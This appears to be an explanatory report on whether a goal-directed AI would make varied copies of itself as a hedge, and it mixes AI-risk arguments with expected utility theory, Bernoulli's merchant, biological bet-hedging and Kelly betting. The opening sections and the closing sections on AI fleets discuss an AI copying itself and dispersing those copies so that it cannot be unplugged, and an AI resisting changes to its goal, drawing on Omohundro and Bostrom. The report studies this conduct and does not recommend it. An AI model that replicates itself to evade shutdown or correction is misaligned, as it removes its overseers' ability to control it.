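# Would a goal-directed AI make varied copies of itself as a hedge against uncertainty?

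## What does it mean for an AI to hedge with its copies?

An AI system is software, so it can run on many machines at once. An AI with a goal and spare computers could therefore set several copies of itself to work on that goal, and it would have to choose whether to make them all alike. To hedge is to give something up now to limit the damage if things go badly. An AI hedges with its copies by making them different on purpose, so that whatever ruins one is less likely to ruin the rest.

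Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagined a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. The robot can't win games if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to guard against that, for example by copying itself or building other agents that work for the same goal. Since damage tends to strike one place at a time, the robot also has a reason to scatter the copies. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued more briefly that the robot should make copies if more copies mean more chess.

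Identical copies of an AI stored in different places protect it against a fire in one building, but not against a bug that every copy shares. Omohundro's argument implies that an AI should spread out its copies, but leaves open whether they should also differ in how they work, what they believe or what they are for.

### Goals and means

An AI is goal-directed to the extent that it uses its abilities and resources to reach some outcome, whether or not it feels any desire. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measure this on a scale from 0, for an agent that acts at random, to 1, for an agent that does as well as its own abilities allow. A weak agent can therefore be fully goal-directed. They had language models build towers from blocks whose heights the models could learn only through noisy measurements. Most models estimated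 a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task but much worse when it was one step in a larger task, so most scored below 1. The models date from early 2025, and the result is better evidence that goal-directedness comes in degrees than evidence about current systems. Arguments about hedging usually assume an agent at the top of the scale.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction with a language model crossing a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the exit in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its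 wrong moves were towards the key. So a real system may not clearly separate instrumental goals from final ones, and the researchers point out that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

An AI that cares only about its goal would value copies only as a means to that goal. A chess-playing AI, for example, would make or vary copies only so far as this helped its chess. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some means, such as staying in existence and keeping one's present goals, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He added that an agent able to copy itself exactly need not care much about any particular body or machine. It has reason to preserve the pursuit of its goal.

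Agents can rarely be sure how their actions will turn out, and expected utility theory is the standard account of how they should choose. Utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

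The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. If they were 4, 2 and 8, the walker would still rank the three outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would yield 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Likewise, whether an AI should hedge depends on how much the thousandth game of chess adds compared with the first, so it is not enough to know that the AI prefers more chess to less.

### What can differ between copies

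It is not obvious what counts as a copy of an AI. A language model consists of weights, the numbers set by training, but an agent built on it also has standing instructions and a conversation history. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that anyone copying such an agent must decide whether to copy only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation so far. If the agent starts seventeen instances of itself to work on one job, it is unclear whether there is now one agent or seventeen. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the philosopher David Chalmers's candidates for what the individual is, including the abstract model and the hardware that runs it. Each has problems because one conversation can pass between machines, one chip can serve many conversations, and a service can switch models partway through a conversation.

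Hedging depends on which parts the instances share, not on the answer to that puzzle. A fault in a shared part can reach all of them. In this report, a copy is a running instance of an AI with the same design and goal as the original. A successor is any system that an AI builds or modifies to carry on its goal, and it may share no code with its maker. A variant is a copy or successor that the AI deliberately makes different in some way, and the ways it can differ are quite unlike one another.

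| What differs | In a chess-playing AI | What the difference might guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Copies in two countries | A fire, a power cut or a seizure at one site |
| Hardware | Chips from two makers | A defect in one kind of chip |
| Software design | Two separately written programs | A bug or security hole in one program |
| Beliefs | Different estimates of how opponents will play | A false picture of the world |
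| Methods | One copy attacks early, another waits for the endgame | A style that opponents learn to beat |
| Final goal | One copy cares about chess, another also about checkers | An error in the goal, if the original thinks there could be one |

In the last row, unlike the others, the copies have different goals, so an argument for varied methods does not carry over to it. The original can judge a variant that opens with an unusual gambit by its results, because that variant is still trying to win at chess. But a variant that also cares about checkers will spend some of its time on checkers, which the original would consider a waste. Omohundro used nearly the same example, in which a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to add checkers to its goal because it would end up playing less chess.

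It may be hard to tell the two kinds of variety apart from outside. *How to Count AIs* notes that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. The original AI could have the same difficulty with its copies. Omohundro expected even replicas to keep protecting themselves individually, since each would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

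Variants with different goals might also stop answering to a single authority. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, contrasts rule by one superintelligence with a multipolar outcome, in which several powers persist and none controls the rest.

### What the AI might be unsure about

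An agent that knew exactly what was coming would build whatever best suited that future. An agent can be uncertain in at least three ways, which call for different kinds of variety in its copies.

An AI's environment may vary unpredictably. The AI might know fairly accurately how often the power fails in each city but not where it will fail next year. Living things face the same problem with drought and frost. Biologists call it bet-hedging when they give up some average reproductive success so that it varies less across generations.

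The AI may also have the wrong model of the world. Its estimate of the failure rate could be badly wrong, or it could have overlooked a class of failures. Putting copies in different cities helps little if they all reason from the same false premise. In some cases the AI may have no good grounds for choosing any single probability, which decision theorists call ambiguity.

Unlike a storm, an adversary such as a hacker or a rival AI can examine one copy, find its weak point and try the same attack on every other copy. The chance that a given design fails therefore changes with what the adversary has learned and how much there is to gain from defeating that design.

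### Risk, and the merchant's ships

Whether uncertainty gives an agent a reason to hedge depends partly on how its utility rises with success, such as the number of games it wins. If every game adds the same utility, a graph of utility against games won is a straight line. The agent is then risk-neutral, so only the average number of wins matters to it, not how widely the possible results spread around that average. If each further game adds less utility than the one before, the line flattens as it climbs. Falling ten games short of the average then reduces utility by more than beating it by ten games increases it. Such an agent is risk-averse and will accept a lower average to narrow the spread.

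Some philosophers think that the bent curve combines how much someone values each extra unit of a good with their attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but is very reluctant to give up a guaranteed minimum. Under expected utility theory, both must have the same flattening curve, although only the first drinker values the second cup less. Giving an AI a straight-line goal would therefore not rule out the second drinker's attitude, unless the AI also maximised expected utility.

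The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli gave the bent curve an exact form in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English version of a Latin paper of 1738. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. The curve is then a logarithm, so doubling a fortune always adds the same amount of utility. He applied it to a merchant, Sempronius, who has 4,000 ducats' worth of goods at home and 8,000 ducats' worth abroad that must come by sea, where one ship in ten sinks.

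If everything travels in one ship, Sempronius has nine chances in ten of ending with 12,000 ducats and one in ten of ending with 4,000. The average value of the cargo is 7,200 ducats. Its value to him is the certain sum that would give the same expected utility:

12,000^0.9 × 4,000^0.1 − 4,000 ≈ 6,751 ducats.

If he divides the goods equally between two ships, both arrive with probability 0.81, exactly one with probability 0.18, and neither with probability 0.01. The average is still 7,200 ducats, but the cargo is now worth 7,033 to him. Using more ships raises the second figure further, though never above 7,200. A risk-neutral merchant would value the cargo at 7,200 however many ships he used.

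The 0.81 comes from multiplying 0.9 by 0.9, which is valid only if the two ships' fates are independent. If their fates are correlated, meaning that the ships tend to sink or arrive together, the benefit of using two ships can disappear. If each ship still sinks one time in ten, but half the time one sinks the other does too, the same formula values the cargo at about 6,907 ducats. If the ships always sink or arrive together, the cargo is worth 6,751 ducats again, the same as with one ship.

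Identical copies of an AI in separate data centres are like ships that sail different seas but were built from the same faulty drawings. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a shared event or flaw disables many units at once. Varying the design is meant to make failures less correlated, but the second-best design is presumably worse than the best. If Sempronius's two ships would otherwise always sink or survive together, he should accept an independent second ship that sinks up to about 16 times in 100 instead of 10. If it would sink more often than that, he is better off with two good ships that share their fate. On this reasoning alone, the risk-neutral merchant should not accept any extra losses.

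Sempronius benefits from hedging partly because much of his fortune is at sea. Bernoulli noted that when someone's wealth is vast compared with the stake, the utility curve is almost straight over the range of possible outcomes. An AI with a bent utility curve might therefore hedge when most of what it has is at risk, but hedge very little when only a small share is.

### For which goals, and when?

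Some goals depend on reaching a threshold, so a smooth curve doesn't describe them. Bernoulli mentioned a prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, and who therefore values that sum far more than a poorer man would. If Sempronius were in a similar position, whether he should divide his cargo would depend on how much of it he needed, even with the same risk to each ship. If he needed all of it, he should use one ship, which has a 90% chance of arriving, because two independent ships have only an 81% chance of both arriving. If half would be enough, he should use two, because the chance that at least one arrives is 99%.

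The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proved more generally, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that for any two actions whose expected consequences differ, infinitely many possible sets of desires make the first more rational and infinitely many others make the second more rational. Making identical copies and making varied ones are two such actions. An argument that an AI would vary its copies therefore can't rest on rationality alone and also needs premises about the AI's goals and situation.

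Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, but few people would be sensible to spend their lives trying to become one. An AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and hoard resources or improve its own mind, because the milk would arrive later. Building a varied fleet of milk-fetchers would also delay the milk, even if the fleet were more reliable. Whether variety is worth pursuing depends on how much failure it prevents, how much that failure matters to the AI's goal, and what the AI must give up to build variants that still work for the goal.

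## Why does natural selection favour varied offspring?

Biologists have worked out when natural selection favours varied offspring even though variety lowers average success. Their answer depends on how populations grow, not on attitudes to risk, since a plant has no goals or plans. Each generation produces the next, so growth factors multiply. A population that doubles one year and halves the next is back where it started, even though its growth factors, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25.

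The ordinary average is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is the constant growth factor that would have produced the same total growth. For two years it is the square root of the product of the two factors, which here is 1, and for n years it is the nth root. If the factor is zero in any year, the geometric mean is zero, however good the other years were.

The two means can differ greatly. Rivoire and Leibler (2018), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, imagine a race between two horses with equal chances. A winning bet on the first pays three times the stake, a winning bet on the second pays half the stake, and a losing bet pays nothing. Putting everything on the first horse has the highest expected return, 1.5 times the stake. A gambler who does this in ten races in a row, reinvesting all the winnings, ends with about 58 times the original sum on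 average. But the gambler has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning every race, which would multiply the money by 59,049, and otherwise ends with nothing.

A population's total growth is the product of its yearly growth factors, so the logarithm of total growth is the sum of their logarithms. Over many years, the average of those logarithms almost certainly settles close to its expected value, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean. The type with the highest geometric mean therefore almost certainly outgrows the others in the long run. John Kelly proposed the same rule for gamblers in 1956. It ranks options as Bernoulli's logarithmic utility does, but here the logarithm comes from multiplying growth factors, not from how much anyone values money. Over a single year the ranking can be different, because the type with the higher arithmetic mean does better on average.

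### Wet years and dry years

*Bet-hedging* (Starrfelt and Kokko, 2012) uses an example that Seger and Brockmann devised in 1987. An annual plant grows where each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and every plant has the same weather. The four types of plant are a dry-year specialist, a wet-year specialist, a generalist that does equally well in both kinds of year, and a mixed type. Each seed of the mixed type grows into a dry-year specialist with probability 0.44 or a wet-year specialist with probability 0.56, regardless of the weather.

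| Type | Success in a dry year | Success in a wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed type | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

Only the proportions between the figures matter, so if 1 stands for 100 seeds, a dry-year specialist leaves 100 seeds in a dry year and 58 in a wet one. The figures for the mixed type are averages over its two kinds of plant, weighted by their shares. In a dry year, for example, its success is 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.776.

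The wet-year specialist has the highest arithmetic mean, but the mixed type has the highest geometric mean and eventually replaces the other three. Its small yearly advantage compounds, so over a century with fifty wet and fifty dry years, it would multiply about 14 times as much as the wet-year specialist. The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean of the four, yet it would also multiply nearly four times as much as the wet-year specialist.

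An approximation shows where the difference comes from. If μ is a type's arithmetic mean and V is the variance of its yearly success (the average squared distance from the mean), the geometric mean is roughly

μ − V / 2μ.

The wet-year specialist is always 0.2 above or below its mean of 0.8, so V is 0.04 and the formula gives 0.8 − 0.04/1.6 = 0.775. Variation lowers the result by 0.025. The mixed type has an arithmetic mean about 0.004 lower than the specialist's, but it avoids nearly all of that reduction.

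### Two ways to reduce the variance

A type's success can be steady from year to year because each plant's success is steady, or because different plants do well in different years. Starrfelt and Kokko separate the two by writing V as ρσ². Here σ² is the variance in the success of a single plant, and ρ is the correlation between two plants of the same type in the same year. The geometric mean then becomes approximately

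μ − ρσ² / 2μ.

Bet-hedging therefore lowers a type's μ in exchange for a lower σ², a lower ρ or both.

The generalist reduces σ² to zero, since every plant does equally well in any weather. Biologists call this conservative bet-hedging. The mixed type has a σ² of about 0.042 (calculated from the table), slightly more than the wet-year specialist's 0.040, so each plant faces about as much risk as a specialist. But ρ falls from 1 to about 0.01, because a bad year for some of the plants is a good year for the rest. This is called diversified bet-hedging. Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two as ends of a continuum, since a type can do some of each.

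For an AI, conservative hedging would mean giving every copy the same sturdy design, and diversified hedging would mean building variants suited to different conditions. A common-cause failure corresponds to a ρ close to 1. Many variants in a diversified fleet would do badly at any given time, even if the AI had designed the fleet well.

The best mix still leaves some variation between wet and dry years. A mixed type with about 49% dry-year specialists would do equally well in both, but the best share is 44%, because wet-year specialists do slightly better on average and a little variation does almost no harm.

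### When each individual has its own luck

Without a shared drought, the gain from spreading risk can be negligible. Starrfelt and Kokko imagine a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or split them between two. Each nest has a 0.5 chance of flooding, independently of the others, and a flood kills everything in the nest. With one nest, she has either no surviving young or two, with equal probability. With two nests, she has none with probability 0.25, one with probability 0.5 and two with probability 0.25. The average is one survivor either way, but using two nests reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5.

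In a large population this reduction gives almost no advantage. If thousands of mothers each put both eggs in one nest, about half lose both and the rest keep both, so the type as a whole does about as well every year. When the risks are independent, the correlation ρ is one divided by the number of individuals of the type, so the penalty for variance nearly disappears.

Starrfelt and Kokko show that in a small population, a type has an advantage if its mean number of offspring minus σ²/N is higher, where σ² is the variance in offspring number and N is the population size. By that rule, a second nest is worth having only if it lowers a mother's mean by less than 0.5/N of an offspring. The limit is one-twentieth of an offspring among ten mothers and one two-thousandth among a thousand. So an AI with many copies, each exposed to separate accidents, would gain little growth by also making them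 different, while an AI with three copies might gain a good deal.

Most real risks fall between a drought that affects everyone and a flood that hits one nest. Suppose three-quarters of the ground is dry in some years and one-quarter in others. The correlation between specialists of the same type then falls to 0.25, and the best share of dry-year specialists falls from 44% to about 30%. If the proportion of dry ground never changed and the population was very large, the best share would be zero, because the wet-year specialist has the highest arithmetic mean fitness.

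The simulation study *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* challenges this conclusion. It found that variation between places favoured about as much variety as variation between years, contrary to what Starrfelt and Kokko had argued. Starrfelt and Kokko's result assumes that the offspring from all places compete in one pool. They point out that if plants compete within each patch instead, the calculation changes and two types may coexist indefinitely. It is safer to conclude that independent luck removes the growth advantage of hedging when offspring that do well in one place can make up for those that do badly in another.

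### A generalist, a mix or a forecast

Varied offspring are one response to a changing environment. A population can also produce generalists, or its members can adjust to cues about coming conditions, which biologists call plasticity. Which response does best depends on how well generalists do across different conditions, how predictable the environment is and how much information the cues provide.

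In the rainfall example, the mixed type beats the generalist only because the generalist scores just 0.785 in both kinds of year. If it scored 0.80, it would beat every other type in the table. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2008) develops this into a general rule. Selection favours a generalist when an intermediate form does fairly well in every environment (a weak trade-off). If that form does poorly in all of them (a strong trade-off), selection can favour a mix, provided that the environment changes for the whole population at once.

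In one model, a frog lays its eggs in temporary ponds. A tadpole that takes longer to become a frog grows larger, but is more likely to die when the pond dries up. Waiting until day 32 helps in both wet and dry years. After that, waiting longer helps in wet years and hurts in dry ones. If the best single age for the change lies between 32 and 34 days, all the tadpoles should change at that age. If it lies between 34 and 48 days, the frog does better to produce some tadpoles that change at 34 days and some that change at 48, with none in between.

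Whether selection favours varied offspring also depends on how often each kind of year occurs. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, consider an organism that can take either of two forms. The first leaves 5 offspring in one kind of year and 1 in the other, and the second leaves 1 and 3. Mixing the forms is best only if the first kind of year occurs with a probability between 1/7 and 5/7. Outside that range, every offspring should take the form that suits the more common kind of year. When the two kinds of year are equally likely, the best mix has 62.5% of the first form and a geometric mean of about 2.47 offspring, against 2.24 for the first form alone.

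Many traits vary continuously, such as the date on which a plant flowers. *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) builds on earlier models that give a similar threshold for these traits. Selection favours variety when the variance of the best value from year to year exceeds the square of the width of the fitness curve, where the width measures how far a plant can be from the best value and still do tolerably well. If that width is ten days, selection favours spreading the dates out only when the best flowering date varies with a standard deviation of more than ten days. If it varies less, selection favours offspring that are as alike as possible. An AI facing small disturbances would have the same reason to keep its copies uniform.

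### What a cue is worth

A plant that could detect a perfectly reliable cue to the coming weather could produce the right specialist every year. In the rainfall example, it would score 1 every year, against a geometric mean of 0.795 for the best mix. It could lose up to a fifth of its seeds to forecasting and still grow faster in the long run than the best mix. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues define the fitness value of a cue in this way, as the greatest reduction in fitness that natural selection would favour in exchange for the ability to detect the cue and respond to it. On a logarithmic scale, this value is the long-run growth rate with the cue minus the rate without it.

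The value of a cue is closely related to mutual information, a measure from communication theory. Uncertainty about the environment is measured by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each state and the sum runs over all the states. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and two equally likely states have an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between a cue and the environment is the average amount by which the cue reduces that entropy.

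In the simplest case, each form survives in only one kind of year. Without a cue, the best strategy is to produce the forms in proportion to the probabilities of the years, regardless of how many offspring each form leaves when it survives. If there are two equally likely kinds of year, half the offspring die every year. A perfect cue lets parents produce only the form that will survive, which doubles the growth factor. On a base-2 log scale, this doubling is a gain of one bit, so the fitness value of the cue exactly equals the mutual information between the cue and the kind of year.

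A cue that is right four times in five provides only about 0.28 bits of information. The population then grows fastest if 80% of its offspring take the form that the cue indicates and 20% take the other, and its growth factor rises by about 21%. An imperfect forecast therefore reduces the best amount of variety but does not eliminate it.

When the wrong form can survive, a cue may be worth less than the information it carries. In the example with 5, 1, 1 and 3 offspring, a perfect cue raises the geometric mean from about 2.47 to 3.87 when the two kinds of year are equally likely, a gain of about 0.65 bits from a one-bit cue. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that a cue's value can never exceed the mutual information if every individual receives the same cue.

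Rivoire and Leibler show that errors in perceiving a cue can supply the variety when individuals perceive it separately. Suppose again that each form survives in only one kind of year, the two kinds are equally likely and readings are right four times in five. If everybody receives the same reading, it misleads the whole population one year in five, so 20% must take the other form as a hedge. If each individual takes its own reading and the errors are independent, about 80% of the population reads correctly every year, and every individual should follow its own reading. The growth factor is then 60% higher than with no cue, compared with 21% higher when the reading is shared.

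Copies of an AI could benefit in the same way if they had separate sensors. Unlike tadpoles, they could also compare their readings, and with enough independent readings they would nearly always agree on the right answer. An AI that can consult its copies and change their software after the forecast arrives therefore needs varied copies less than a plant needs varied seeds. It still needs them for events that come without warning or happen faster than it can respond.

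### Evidence from deserts, bacteria and flies

Bet-hedging in the strict sense has to lower average success, so many things that look like bet-hedging are not. Haaland and colleagues give the example of a small bird that carries extra fat in winter to survive cold nights, although the weight slows its escape from predators. They call this insurance because the fat raises the bird's average success. Starrfelt and Kokko make the same objection to a study of frogs that spread their eggs over several nests. Those frogs had more offspring on average, so bet-hedging isn't needed to explain their behaviour.

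Desert annuals are the classic case. If all of a plant's seeds sprouted together, one drought could leave it with no descendants, but some stay dormant in the soil for a year or more. In 1966 Dan Cohen modelled what fraction should sprout each year. In the simplest version, where a sprouting seed survives only in a good year, the best fraction equals the probability of a good year. A species whose success varies more from year to year should therefore keep more of its seeds dormant.

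*Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals* (Venable, 2007) examined this idea in plants. The records cover 21 years at Tumamoc Hill in Arizona, where most of the variation in reproduction comes from growing-season rain. The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* reports that a smaller fraction of seeds sprouted each year in species with more variable reproductive success. This is good evidence because the theory predicted the direction of the pattern across several species, but those species may differ in other ways that affect dormancy.

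In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging* (2009), Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues tested whether hedging can evolve where there was none before. They grew twelve lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in broth for 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken vessels. They ended each round when a new kind of colony appeared and started the next from a single colony of that kind, so a line could continue only by producing a different kind of colony from the one that began the round.

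Bacteria in two of the twelve lines evolved to switch at random between growing a capsule around the cell and going without one, so a single strain produced two kinds of colony. Both lines kept switching for the remaining seven rounds. None of the control lines evolved switching. The researchers then put one switching strain through the same regime but ignored the new colonies it produced by switching. New mutants drove it to extinction every time, so it had survived because of its variety and not because it grew faster than its rivals.

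The strain had accumulated nine mutations, and the last of them caused the switching. When the researchers repeated one round from the strain's immediate ancestor, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts. It evolved in none of 138 attempts from the original bacterium. The last mutation could also make the original bacterium switch, but did not make it grow better. A useful hedge can therefore fail to evolve because the earlier steps have not happened. An AI designing its own variants would not have to wait for those steps.

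The experiment also made hedging less of a disadvantage than it usually is. A strain that keeps producing unsuitable cells normally loses out to one that does not. Beaumont and colleagues removed that competition by starting each round from one colony, which they say "negated the cost of bet hedging". Their result shows that random switching can evolve and help a lineage survive when conditions require novelty, but not that the benefit would outweigh the usual disadvantage.

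Variety can also arise within one lifetime. In *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, Maloney, Ye and colleagues tracked 252 fruit flies in circular arenas and recorded whether each tended to circle clockwise or anticlockwise. The preferences changed spontaneously over hours and days. The researchers then tested flies from ten inbred lines in a Y-shaped maze three times a week for three weeks. The lines differed in how varied their flies were at the start and in how much each fly's preference changed later, and a line that was high on one measure was not necessarily high on the other.

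To see when such changes might help, they simulated populations using 43 kinds of environmental records from 118,618 sites. Some random change within a fly's life was advantageous under about 12% of the records. Slow fluctuations favoured flies that differed from each other from the start, faster ones favoured flies that changed during their lives, and very fast ones favoured flies that were all alike and suited to average conditions. In a simpler model, where a mismatch with the environment is fatal, the best share of the population to switch in each period equals the probability that the environment switches. The differences between the fly lines suggest that evolution could alter these traits, but Maloney and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that selection produced the traits, since the changes could be a side effect of something else.

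*Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* sets out six grades of evidence for bet-hedging, proposed by the biologist Andrew Simons. The lowest is a description of a trait that might be a hedge. The fifth is an experiment in which the trait raises geometric mean fitness in a fluctuating environment, and the sixth is a match between the amount of variety and the amount that theory predicts. The paper, which compared the light preferences of flies from Finland and Kenya, claims only the first three grades.

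Few studies have found a quantitative match, the strongest evidence for bet-hedging. In 2010 Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues cited two as the best examples, Venable's work on desert annuals and a 2009 study by Simons. They also warned that observers often can't tell whether organisms vary at random or are responding to cues. In 2015 *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, by Kain, Zhang and colleagues, still described the evidence for bet-hedging as "scarce". *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* reports a negative result in annual killifish, which seem obvious candidates for hedging because they live in pools that dry up. Species in less predictable places did not vary more in how fast they developed.

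## Does an expected-utility maximiser have the same reason to hedge?

Natural selection favours varied offspring when variety raises the geometric mean of fitness across generations, even if it lowers the arithmetic mean. This explains which organisms are common after many generations, but an AI need not want what selection favours. An AI that maximises expected utility ranks its options by how much it values their possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so it may not choose the variety that selection would favour.

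### One gamble, two answers

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) describes a population in which every individual must choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. In 60% of generations, *a* yields three offspring and *b* yields none. In the other 40%, the results are reversed. Everyone in a generation faces the same conditions, and nobody can foresee them.

An individual that wants as many offspring as possible should choose *a*, which yields 1.8 on average, against 1.2 for *b*. But a lineage that always chooses *a* dies out in the first bad generation. The chance that it survives ten generations is the chance that all ten are good, which is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If it does survive, each founder has 3^10 = 59,049 descendants. The average across all possible histories is therefore 1.8^10, or about 357 descendants per founder, even though the lineage has a 99.4% chance of extinction.

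Suppose instead that each individual chooses a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. About 60% of a large population then chooses a, so the population grows by a factor of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 in a good generation and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 in a bad one. It never dies out. The average factor is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.56, so each founder has an average of 1.56^10, or about 85, descendants after ten generations. The most likely mix, six good generations and four bad ones, gives about 71. Ten bad generations give about 6. Ten good ones give about 357, so the best result for this strategy only equals the average result for "always a".

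Brennan and Lo prove that the 60/40 mixers eventually dominate, because every other type's numbers shrink exponentially towards zero relative to theirs. But an agent that values every descendant equally chooses "always a", because it gives 357 expected descendants and the mix gives 85. A longer horizon strengthens this preference. Over 100 generations, "always a" gives about 1.6 million times as many expected descendants as the mix, although the chance that it leaves any descendants is less than 1 in 10^22.

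If many AIs faced this gamble repeatedly, nearly all the survivors would be mixers, however few had mixed at the start. But an AI that valued its copies linearly could accept this forecast about survivors and still choose *a*.

Bacteria face a milder version of the problem. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny, 2023) models cells that either grow or lie dormant. A growing cell divides when there is no antibiotic and dies at a high dose, while a dormant cell survives either way but does not divide. If the antibiotic arrives 10% of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run with 20% of its cells dormant. The expected number of cells is highest with none dormant, but then the first dose kills the whole population. An AI deciding how many copies to keep switched off as backups would face much the same calculation if one event could destroy all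 the running ones.

Selection can also make organisms look risk-averse. In another of Brennan and Lo's cases, individuals choose between a safe action that always produces the same number of offspring and a risky one with two equally likely results. If the safe action yields 3 offspring and the risky action's bad result is 2, then by their formula the good result must be 4.5 for selection to favour using both actions equally. The risky action then averages 3.25 offspring, a premium of 0.25 over the safe one. This premium comes entirely from the way populations compound, so an AI that had not gone through this kind of selection would have no particular reason to require it.

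### How far the utility curve has to bend

An AI with a bent utility curve may hedge in the same gamble, and for one standard family of curves the best split has a simple formula. These curves have constant relative risk aversion, so the agent's willingness to risk a given fraction of what it has does not depend on how much it has. A number g measures how sharply the curve bends. The utility of x copies is x^(1−g)/(1−g), except when g is 1, where it is the logarithm of x, which is Bernoulli's curve. When g is 0, the curve is the straight line of a risk-neutral agent.

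Let p be the probability that a pays off and f the share of copies that the AI assigns to a. Each copy on the right action becomes three, and each copy on the wrong one is lost. With u for utility, the expected utility after one period is

p × u(3f) + (1 − p) × u(3(1 − f)).

An extra copy adds utility in proportion to x^(−g), where x is the number that the AI would otherwise have. At the best split, moving a few copies from b to a must add as much expected utility in the good case as it removes in the bad one. The threes cancel, which leaves

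p × f^(−g) = (1 − p) × (1 − f)^(−g), and so f/(1 − f) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/g).

With p = 0.6, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 1.5. When g is 1, the AI assigns copies to a and b in that ratio, so 60% go to a and 40% to b. When g is 1/2, it squares the ratio to get 2.25 and assigns 69% of the copies to a. When g is 0.1, it raises 1.5 to the tenth power and assigns 98% to a. As g approaches 0, the share assigned to a approaches 100%.

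Because the periods are independent, an agent with one of these curves would use the same split in every period. The table shows the results after ten periods for each original copy, assuming a fleet large enough to divide in any proportion.

| Risk aversion g | Share on a | Expected copies after ten periods | Copies after six good periods and four bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 357 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 69% | 121 | 58 |
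| 1 | 60% | 85 | 71 |
| 2 | 55% | 70 | 67 |
| Very large | 50% | 58 | 58 |

Only the agent with a g of 1 hedges as much as selection favours. Agents with a lower g hedge less, and agents with a higher g hedge more. Even an agent with a very small g hedges somewhat here, because the wrong action destroys everything assigned to it, and in this family of curves the last few survivors are extremely valuable. An agent whose curve is less steep near zero might not hedge at all.

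### Does playing for a long time settle it?

One might think that any sensible agent would behave like the mixers if it played for long enough. The best-known argument of this kind is John Kelly's, for a gambler who keeps reinvesting the winnings. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, explain that maximising expected wealth would eventually ruin such a gambler, so Kelly proposed maximising the long-run growth rate instead. In Brennan and Lo's gamble, this rate is

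log 3 + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f equals p, as in the 60/40 mix.

Leo Breiman later proved two results in Kelly's favour, which Tal and Tran also report. Over an endless series of bets, the ratio of the Kelly gambler's wealth to that of anyone using an essentially different strategy almost certainly grows without limit. The Kelly gambler also has the shortest expected time to reach a very large target.

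*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* makes the related argument that expected wealth is an average over many histories that could have happened, while a real gambler lives through only one and cannot go back. The relevant quantity is then the growth rate of wealth over time, which leads to the same formula as Bernoulli's logarithm.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to this reasoning in a 1971 paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (reprinted as Samuelson, 2011). He accepted that the Kelly gambler is "virtually certain" to end up richer over a long enough sequence, but this does not mean that the Kelly strategy has the highest expected utility. For every curve in the family above except the logarithm, another strategy is better however many periods there are, and the Kelly strategy does not become a good approximation to the best one as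 the number grows.

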